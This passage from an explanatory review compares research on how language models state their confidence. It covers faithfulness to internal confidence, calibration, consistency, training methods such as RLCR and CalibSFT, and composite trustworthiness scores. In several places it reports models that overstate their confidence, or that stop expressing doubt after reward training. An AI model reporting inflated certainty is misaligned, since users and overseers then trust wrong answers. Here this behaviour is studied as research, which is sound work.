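For a given correlation r, the distance is smallest when σc = rσs. At a correlation of 0.135, this means stated confidence varies only 13.5% as much as internal confidence. Ranking models by distance alone would therefore favour reports that hardly vary, much like Model 3's. Ranking them by correlation alone would not penalise a model that overstated its confidence by 30 points on every answer.

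Faithfulness and reliability also diverged on the Ruin Names task, in which the model picks the funniest misspelling of an artist's or film's name. Accuracy was fairly low, but the correlation between stated and internal confidence was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both kinds of confidence may have depended on how familiar the options looked.

The team also added remarks before the question that shouldn't affect confidence. Praise raised the average reported confidence of three models from 8.43 to 8.81 out of ten and lowered the correlation between reported and internal confidence from 0.266 to 0.130. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised the average to 8.65 and lowered the correlation to 0.178. The averages rose by less than half a point, so a consistency test that compared only averages could have missed most of the effect. Telling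 the models that their confidence should reflect their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

The correlations were often higher on trivia questions with free-form answers, where the team used semantic entropy as the internal measure. Instruction-tuned models had correlations between 0.153 and 0.591, higher than those of their base versions in nine of ten pairs. On questions about a passage of text, most correlations were close to zero. The average of 0.135 therefore describes one internal measure on one kind of task.

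Most of the models have at most 14 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model of 2026. The regression is correlational, so it doesn't show that making a model spread out its reports would have the same effects. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge* uses at most 200 questions from each of its larger datasets, although its resampling checks suggest this had little effect on the main results.

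### Better calibration with half the resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different ways of asking a model for its confidence measure the same thing. They gave five Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions and asked for confidence in three formats. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing.

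Before the experiment, the team set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as equivalent. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions. If two formats were equally noisy measures of one underlying confidence, the correlation between them would equal their repeatability. A repeatability of 0.126 would limit their correlation with any other signal to √0.126 ≈ 0.35.

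Some of the disagreement comes from saturation. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, which left little variation for the other formats to match. But saturation doesn't explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. Under the scoring rule, answering with probability t of being right earns t − 2(1 − t) = 3t − 2 points on average, so passing makes sense only when t is below two thirds. The models may have failed to apply the scoring rule, or their stated numbers may not have reflected the confidence they used to decide.

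The team then compared three confidence signals on 842 questions that had all three. For stated confidence, the team converted the five labels to probabilities and recalibrated them for each combination of model and question set. The probe used the model's hidden states from before it answered, and sampling agreement used ten answers per question.

| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
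| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The models were right on about 28% of these questions, and in nine of the ten combinations their recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%. As with Model 3, the calibration error of stated confidence was low mainly because it stayed near the average accuracy. Sampling agreement had a larger calibration error but twice the resolution, which gave it a better Brier score.

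Recalibration can also make confidence look far more faithful than it is. Over all the test questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Recalibrating within each combination moves both signals towards that combination's accuracy, so they rise and fall together from one combination to the next even if they differ on individual questions. To measure faithfulness, an evaluator would have to calculate the correlation within each combination.

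These results come from a single family of models with at most 7 billion parameters. The matched comparison covers only ten of the study's 30 combinations. The probe, trained to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, is an uncertain measure of internal confidence. In half of the combinations with a usable probe, it did no better at the first informative layer than a classifier given only the words of the question.

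### A different result from larger models

Stated confidence can predict correctness better than sampling agreement does. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated together with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. All three further answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

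Larger models may report their confidence better, but the two studies also used different measures. One measured agreement with three answers, which can take only four values, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used ten samples and grouped them by meaning. Such differences in protocol can reverse a comparison, as they did in Kim and Kang's experiments. The exact AUROCs are also uncertain because there were so few errors.

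Sonnet's results nevertheless resemble Model 2's. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.049, while its sampling agreement scored 0.148. If Sonnet had reported its sampling agreement with perfect faithfulness, its Brier score would have been about three times as high.

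## What happens to the other dimensions when one is improved?

Training Claude Sonnet 5 to report its sampling agreement would have made it more faithful but less reliable. Whether such a loss is inevitable depends on whether the training changes only the model's stated confidence or also its internal confidence and its answers.

### Trade-offs that no method can avoid

An internally overconfident model can't become both faithful and calibrated if training changes only its stated confidence. If it has 90% internal confidence in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, stating 80% misses both by ten points. For any stated confidence c between internal confidence s and accuracy t,

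|c − s| + |c − t| = |s − t|

Within that range, improving faithfulness by one point worsens calibration by one point, but outside it both can improve. For example, a model that states 100% becomes more faithful and better calibrated by moving to 90%. Most untrained models state numbers near the top of the scale, so many interventions can improve both until the stated numbers reach that range.

Stated confidence can be both faithful and calibrated when a model's internal confidence equals its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident internally but gets 70% of answers right, training could lower its internal confidence to 70%, so that a stated 70% meets both standards, or raise its accuracy to 90%, so that a stated 90% does. Partly closing the difference also helps, because the smallest possible sum of the faithfulness and calibration gaps equals the difference that remains.

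Consistency can conflict with faithfulness in a similar way. If rewording a question lowers the model's internal confidence from 90% to 60%, a faithful report has to fall too, which makes it inconsistent across wordings. This conflict also ends if internal confidence stops depending on the wording. Other losses, such as lower accuracy, come from particular methods, and a better method might avoid them.

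### Training the stated number against an answer key

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to state better confidences. The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The training program then reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible report, from 0% to 100%, and calculates

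Loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model gives probability 0.8 to "90" and 0.2 to "50", the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698. Shifting probability towards lower numbers reduces the loss. If the model gets 70% of many similar questions right, always stating 70% gives the lowest average loss, for the same reason that the average Brier score is lowest at the true probability.

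Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest the true one. Such a model would also give the same number whenever the request was repeated, but the proof doesn't cover reworded requests.

The team trained on 2,000 multi-step questions from HotpotQA. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
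|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The training used only percentages, but Llama's AUROC also rose, from 0.572 to 0.651, when it had to answer "high", "medium" or "low". The improvement therefore carries over to another format. Consistency requires a given answer to get equivalent ratings in both formats, and a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that.

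Li and colleagues suggest that their results reflect a meaningful alignment between stated confidence and the model's underlying uncertainty, but their main results compare stated confidence only with correctness, which isn't enough to show that alignment. When they trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so ratings can become more reliable without being based on the confidence they are supposed to express.

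### Rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a solution the model is sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

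Reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. This might seem to encourage deliberate mistakes with 0% confidence, but those earn nothing. For an answer with probability t of being right, the expected reward is

t² − (c − t)²

The model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, stating 50% confidence in an answer that has an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while stating 0% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong would score 0.

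The team developed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA that sometimes left out the evidence needed to answer.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
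| Six other datasets: before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Six other datasets: correctness reward only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets: RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A model that always states 100% has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate. The model trained with the correctness reward fits this pattern on both sets of questions (0.37 and 0.46), so it had apparently almost stopped expressing doubt. Its ECE on HotpotQA improved only because it got more answers right. RLCR lost less than one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and improved both calibration and discrimination.

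In one variant of the method, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply, possibly because the fine-tuning made it forget some of what it had learned. The version without the fine-tuning kept its accuracy.

RLCR also seems to have improved consistency. Damani and colleagues report that confidence varied less between chains of reasoning that reached the same answer, and that the model less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The second result is more informative, because a model that always reported nearly the same high confidence would pass only the first test.

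"Beyond Binary Rewards" doesn't compare the confidence its RLCR model reports with the same model's internal confidence. Token probability would be a poor reference for that comparison. In the model trained for correctness alone, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, because the reasoning had usually settled the answer before the model wrote it down. If the same happens under RLCR, a well-calibrated report will look unfaithful when compared with token probability.

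### Numbers that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that a model actually produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models before such training and found that fewer than 5% of their reports were below 50%. The paper shows that the push towards a particular number is

πᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

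where πᵢ is the probability of stating that number, uᵢ is its expected reward and ū is the average reward over all the numbers. Suppose a model gets 60% of some questions right and can state only 95% or 60%. If it states 60% one time in a hundred, the push towards 60% is about 0.0012. If it already states 60% half the time, the push is 0.031, about 25 times as strong.

During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell but the AUROC didn't rise, which the paper attributes to a lack of exploration. In the final tests, however, average AUROC on eight mathematics datasets was 0.824 after RLCR, up from 0.719 in the untrained model. Confidence still changed too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

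The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets the confidence target

c* = 0.5 × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + 0.5 × y

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target confidence is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one, and the average is still 60%. The program then draws the same number of examples for each target, so the model is trained on low and middling values as well as high ones. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

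The next table also includes ReDoubt, which first trains the model for correctness, then stops training the reasoning and tunes only the confidence.

| | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
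| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.811 | 0.169 | 0.699 | 0.240 |
| CalibSFT, then ReDoubt | 0.870 | 0.143 | 0.739 | 0.189 |

On tasks outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC, so of the two parts of reliability, calibration improved and discrimination worsened. Adding reinforcement learning removed that trade-off. ReDoubt was better calibrated than RLCR outside mathematics and slightly worse calibrated on mathematics. Their accuracies differed by less than half a point, which suggests that training reasoning and confidence together did little harm to RLCR's accuracy.

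### Prompting for faithfulness

*MetaFaith* is meant to improve faithfulness without changing the model's weights. A strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, follows a "master" prompt to write system prompts that describe an assistant with a keen sense of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. The model under test receives one of these system prompts.

On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's average cMFG rose from 0.57 with a simple request for hedging to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.53 to 0.72–0.74. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred the new responses 83% of the time. But instructions with only the hedging examples and no mention of self-awareness already brought both models to about 0.69. Since a constant decisiveness of 0.5 can also score 0.75, some of the gain may come from more hedging in general rather than better-placed hedging. The main evaluation doesn't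 test whether the new hedges matched correctness better.

The paper also tests the reverse influence by applying three calibration methods to four models on four datasets and measuring cMFG. Without these methods, all the cMFG scores were above 0.5. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidences with one number, chosen to reduce ECE. It raised cMFG in eight of the 16 cases, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts the model for facts and reflection before its confidence, lowered the scores to between 0.17 and 0.29. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words, lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.17.

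The paper concludes that calibrating to facts can harm faithfulness, but the lowest scores are hard to interpret as evidence of this. If an answer's internal confidence is 50%, the confidence expressed by its wording can't differ from that by more than 50 points. So if single-claim responses are spread over the whole confidence scale, cMFG can't fall below 0.25. SAR also estimates confidence without rewriting the answer, so its scores probably reflect a change in the internal measure more than worse wording. The results for temperature scaling are easier to believe, and they show no general conflict between factual calibration and faithfulness.

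### Fine-tuning for faithfulness

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models on their own answers with hedges added, without using an answer key. The model first answers each question ten times. For each answer, a program counts how many of the other nine don't contradict it and converts that share into a phrase. If eight answers name Jefferson and two name Monroe, each Jefferson answer agrees with seven of the other nine (78%) and gets "quite likely". Each Monroe answer agrees with one (11%) and gets "almost impossible". A second model rewrites each answer to include its phrase, and the first model trains on all ten. Because the training data keep the original proportion of each answer, the model should learn when to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer.

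The cMFG of OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, and almost as much on two datasets not used in training. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 points. The main results include no calibration scores.

The figures from Eikema and colleagues nevertheless suggest a large improvement in calibration on PopQA. If each hedge is assigned the midpoint of its confidence range, the tuned model expressed an average confidence of about 29% and got about 22% of the answers right. The original model seldom hedged and was right 24% of the time, so its wording overstated its accuracy by roughly 75 points. Both versions were overconfident, but the original's wording expressed so much more confidence than the model had internally that making the wording faithful also brought it closer to the model's accuracy.

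The method's phrasing can also mislead users. The tuned model attached "impossible" to 34% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" to another 20%. A user who reads that it is almost impossible that a certain person directed a film will take this as a denial rather than the model's best guess.

Claims that two dimensions improved together can also depend on terminology. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* adjusts an internal signal using correct and incorrect answers before turning it into words. It reports gains in both calibration and "faithfulness", but both are measures of reliability. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning on worked solutions made Llama less faithful, but this before-and-after test didn't focus on accuracy, so the effect on reliability is unknown.

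### Distilling repeated answers into one report

A developer might avoid repeated sampling by training a model to state the resulting confidence estimate in a single reply. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers to each question set its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained Gemma on its most common answer to each question, paired with that target.

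The plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching Gemma mistakes. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target confidence of 95%, and Gemma learned to state high confidence whatever the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping after this result.

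Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Gemma now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The change restored discrimination but not accuracy, which was still only 49.7%. Cacioli had not preregistered the change and tested it on only one model with one random seed.

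Cacioli calls the training target self-consistency, but it is based on how many samples are correct rather than how many match each other. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its sampling agreement would be 100% and its target 5%. The training therefore used the answer key, and on repeated mistakes it moved Gemma's reported confidence away from its sampling agreement. Cacioli didn't measure how far the final reported confidence was from that agreement.

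Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, added a small readout to Qwen2.5-7B that predicts a confidence from the question alone. They trained it on the two targets separately, first on the model's sampling agreement for more than 560,000 questions, then on correctness for 1,000. The table shows AUROC on two of the five datasets that supplied training questions, and the average over all five.

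| | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement itself | 0.807 | 0.554 | 0.736 |
| Readout trained on agreement | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.712 |
| Readout trained on agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.844 |
| Readout trained on 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.734 |

The readout trained on sampling agreement separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as agreement itself, so it was also weak on 2WikiMultihopQA. Training on correctness labels removed this weakness, but only by making the readout rank many questions differently from agreement. This trade-off is unavoidable when a model's internal confidence is a poor guide to the truth. With the same 1,000 labels, the readout still did much better if it had first learned to predict agreement. These results are for a number read from hidden states, not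 for confidence expressed in words.

### Bringing internal confidence closer to accuracy

The way to remove the otherwise unavoidable trade-off is to improve the internal signal, and there is some evidence that training can do this. In the paper on confidence priors, CalibSFT also improved the calibration of confidence taken from token probabilities or from voting among repeated answers. That should also bring these signals closer to the stated confidence, though the paper's main results don't measure the distance.

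A model's internal signal is sometimes better calibrated than its stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model's hidden states had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, with almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758). Forecasts the model stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. Moving the stated confidence towards the probe's estimates would improve both calibration and agreement with the internal signal, but the probe learned from actual outcomes, so it may not show what the model itself "believed".

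Training a model for reliability can also end up training something closer to faithfulness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, each with a readout on its hidden states, to predict the probability each model would give to the right option in a multiple-choice question. They compared the predictions with this probability and with how strongly the model concentrated its probability on any one option, right or wrong.

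For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, the readout's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical topics absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. Most of the other models showed the same contrast. Near the training data, the readout had learned to identify which answers were right, but further away it mainly tracked concentration.

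The two signals differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. On many such medical questions, the readout greatly overestimated accuracy, and it never went below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Yax and colleagues measured a readout from models that could no longer answer questions after the training, so a chatbot's stated confidence might behave differently.

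## Can one trustworthiness score be justified?

A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether to approve one, has to turn many measurements into one decision. A single trustworthiness score would make that easier, but it could hide the differences that matter most.

### The case for one number

Someone who refuses to combine the measurements still has to pick a model, and in doing so weighs faithfulness against reliability without writing the weights down. A published formula at least lets other people dispute the weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, adds that the public finds one index easier to interpret than many separate indicators. It also describes opponents of such indices, who would publish a good set of indicators without combining them because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

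Researchers already combine some of these measurements. The Brier score merges calibration and discrimination, and nobody has to choose weights for it by hand.

The best argument for a single score comes from decision theory. Suppose a company earns £1 from each right answer it uses, loses £4 on each wrong one, and neither gains nor loses when it discards an answer. The expected profit from a model is then a single number, and calibration and discrimination matter only because they affect it.

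### A score based on decisions

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a general measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine a user who accepts an answer if its stated confidence s is at least a threshold t, and discards it otherwise. An accepted right answer scores 1, an accepted wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), and a discarded answer scores 0. With a threshold of 80%, an accepted wrong answer scores −0.8/0.2 = −4, so accepting and discarding have the same expected score when the answer is 80% likely to be right.

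Since users differ in how cautious they are, BAS averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Users with thresholds up to s accept the answer, and adding up their gains and losses gives

U = s, if the answer is right

U = s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong

BAS is the mean of U over all answers. A right answer stated at 90% confidence scores 0.9. A wrong one scores −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. Underconfidence is penalised much less, since a right answer stated at 1% scores only 0.99 less than one stated at 100%. If an answer has probability p of being right and is stated with confidence s, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so BAS is a proper score.

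The next table applies this to Models 1, 2 and 3 from the worked case. Each model gets 70% of one half of the questions right and 30% of the other. Model 1 states 90% confidence on the first half and 50% on the second, Model 2 states 70% and 30%, and Model 3 states 50% on both.

| User's threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
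| 40% | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| All thresholds (BAS) | – | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.153 |

Model 2 is never worse than the others, because it states the true probability for both kinds of question. Whether Model 1 or Model 3 is better depends on the user's threshold for accepting an answer. At 60%, the user correctly accepts Model 1's answers to the easier half of the questions but discards all of Model 3's answers. At 80%, Model 1's overconfidence makes the user accept answers that lose money. Model 3 scores better on BAS, although the two have the same Brier score.

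Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, all older than the current frontier models. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and ranked their answers almost equally well. Llama had a lower BAS (−2.97 against −1.26) because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was more accurate than Mistral Small (11.7% against 5.0%) but had a much lower BAS (−5.06 against −1.68).

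Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most likely one, raised its BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibrating its stated confidence on 1,000 other questions raised the score to 0.024. For comparison, a user who discarded every answer would score 0, and a model with Llama's accuracy of 19.4% that stated 19.4% confidence every time would score about 0.020. Recalibration therefore stopped Llama's confidence from being harmful but did not make it noticeably more informative.

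Under the BAS formula, a wrong answer stated at 100% confidence scores minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to 8.21. A cap of 99% would limit it to 3.62. Model 4 in the worked case states 100% for a quarter of its answers, and its BAS would be −0.36 with the 99.99% cap and −0.02 with the 99% cap. Real models often state 100%, so the choice of cap can have a large effect on their scores.

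Treating all thresholds as equally important is also a choice. Wu and colleagues give a version with a weight w(t) for each threshold, and prove that honest reporting stays optimal for any positive weights. When they gave high thresholds more weight in a test of three models, the scores fell, but the order of the models stayed the same on all three question sets.

With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), which favours less cautious users, the contribution of an answer becomes

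U = y − (s − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is correctness minus the Brier penalty, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. Wu and colleagues list the Brier score as having no decision-theoretic derivation, but for models that give the same answers it produces the same ranking as this weighted version of BAS. Choosing between the two scores therefore means choosing how much very cautious users should count. A proper score still contains weights, even though nobody has to pick them by hand.

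BAS is a defensible single score for one dimension, reliability. It uses no internal measure, so it can't detect unfaithful reports. It reflects inconsistency only through the losses that inconsistency causes.

### An average that can't separate three models

The simplest way to combine all three dimensions is to average 1 − ECE, faithfulness (1 minus the average gap between verbalised and internal confidence) and consistency (1 minus the average standard deviation across wordings).

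| | 1 − ECE | Faithfulness | Consistency | Equal weights | Reliability counted twice | Faithfulness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, all three models score 0.933, even though Model 1 is overconfident, Model 2 is well calibrated, and Model 3 gives every answer the same confidence. Doubling the weight of reliability puts Model 2 ahead of Model 1, while doubling the weight of faithfulness puts Model 1 ahead. Models 2 and 3 score the same under any weights, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

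A better measure of reliability would fix that last fault, but the composite score would still depend on the assumptions that its parts reflect one trait, that they share a scale, that the weights are defensible, and that strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another.

### One trait or several?

Measurement theory distinguishes two kinds of construct. In a reflective construct, one underlying trait produces all the measurements, as a room's temperature produces the readings of several thermometers. The readings rise and fall together, and averaging them cancels some of the error. In a formative construct, the parts make up the thing being measured. A family's wealth, for example, consists of its savings, house and pension. These needn't rise together, and leaving one out changes what the total means.

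*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers on the subject, adopts a definition of a system's actual trustworthiness as a latent construct, a hidden property that researchers infer from measurements. It distinguishes this from perceived trustworthiness, a person's assessment of the system. If consistency, faithfulness and reliability all reflected one latent construct, models that scored well on one should usually score well on the others.

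Researchers who study people's trust in AI test this kind of assumption with factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying traits explain a pattern of answers. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), the answers to a trust questionnaire fitted four distinct dimensions. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) validates a questionnaire with three subscales, including trust in a system's performance and trust that it cares about the user. It nevertheless lets researchers who need one number average the three with equal weights, because its theory specifies three bases of trust.

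The evidence on models gives little support to the idea that trustworthiness is a single trait. Xia and colleagues found that their consistency measures were largely independent of calibration. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models and found that the instruction-tuned ones gave slightly more faithful reports, as measured by correlation, but were much worse calibrated.

That leaves the formative reading, under which the parts don't have to correlate. The builder of the score must then argue that these parts, and no others, make up trustworthiness. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. The OECD handbook recommends comparing an index with outcomes it ought to predict. In the handbook's example, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index accounts for 47% of the variation in income per head among OECD countries. The equivalent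 test for a trustworthiness score would be whether people who use higher-scoring models make fewer serious mistakes.

### Putting the dimensions on one scale

ECE, faithfulness and consistency can all range from 0 to 1, but a difference of 0.1 doesn't mean the same on each. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the ECE of verbalised confidence was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA, while its robustness was 0.99 and 0.98. In a plain average of such numbers, consistency would have almost no effect on the ranking, despite having a third of the weight.

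The ranking also depends on the choice of measure. If 1 − Brier score replaces 1 − ECE in the equal-weight average, the tie disappears and Model 1 (0.917) leads Model 2 (0.863) and Model 3 (0.850). Model 2 loses its advantage because even perfect reports have a Brier score of 0.21 on these questions.

A common remedy is to rescale every measure so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. Models 1 to 3 remain tied under this method, now at 0.667. But if we add a fifth model with an ECE of 0.6 and middling scores for faithfulness and consistency, the range of ECE widens and the rescaled gap between Models 1 and 2 shrinks. Model 1 then rises to 0.889 while Model 2 stays at 0.667. The ranking of Models 1 and 2 therefore depends on whether the comparison includes a bad model that nobody would buy.

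Ranking the models on each measure and adding up the ranks avoids the problem of units, but has a similar defect. The handbook gives an example of four countries ranked on seven indicators, in which country a wins with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. Removing d and recalculating the points puts c first and a last.

### Who sets the weights?

Weights are "essentially value judgements", according to the OECD handbook, and that includes equal weights. The weight each property receives also depends on how the builder groups the measures. If the three parts of consistency (robustness, stability and coherence) each counted equally with faithfulness and reliability, consistency would receive three fifths of the total.

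Statistical methods don't settle which weights to use. For the Technology Achievement Index, factor analysis gave patents 17% of the weight, while having people compare indicators in pairs gave them 9%. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with the weights from the paired comparisons. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that maximise its score. Models 1, 2 and 3 would all get a perfect 1 under this method, since all the weight could be placed on consistency for each of them.

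Organisations can instead consult people with a stake in the result. The OECD had a group of experts advise on the variables and weights for its fiscal advocacy index. This makes the judgement legitimate within that group, but a doctor and an AI safety researcher could reasonably disagree about how much faithfulness matters.

Even weights that work in one setting may fail in another. Meyer and colleagues studied the related problem of combining confidence signals and found that a fixed mixture didn't carry over between the two model families they tested.

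### Does strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another?

An average lets a high score on one measure fully compensate for low scores on others. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means (the fourth root of the product of the scores) are 2.14 and 6. A one-point gain also raises a geometric mean more when it is made on a low score. Raising one of the first country's 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, whereas raising one of the second country's 6s to 7 increases its geometric mean by only 4%.

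Stated confidence can easily score well on consistency, which can hide poor calibration in a combined score. On PopQA, the average of 1 − ECE (0.39), robustness (0.98) and stability (0.98) is a respectable 0.78, even though stated confidence differs from accuracy by a mean of 61 points. The geometric mean is only slightly lower, at 0.72. It also gives Models 1, 2 and 3 the same score, because each has one component score of 0.8 and two of 1.

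A deeper objection is that adding the dimensions up makes sense only if the rate at which we would trade one for another doesn't depend on the rest, a condition called preference independence. The handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, in which several acidifying pollutants together do far more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

Stated confidence breaks the condition too. Suppose a model is overconfident but separates easy questions from hard ones. Its consistency is valuable, because someone who knows its record can read "90%" as 70% every time. If a model gives 50% for every question, its consistency has no value. How much calibration we should give up for consistency therefore depends on how well the model discriminates between easy and hard questions. The value of faithfulness likewise depends on whether the model's internal confidence is accurate, because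 a faithful report passes on any error to users.

### What people infer from stated confidence

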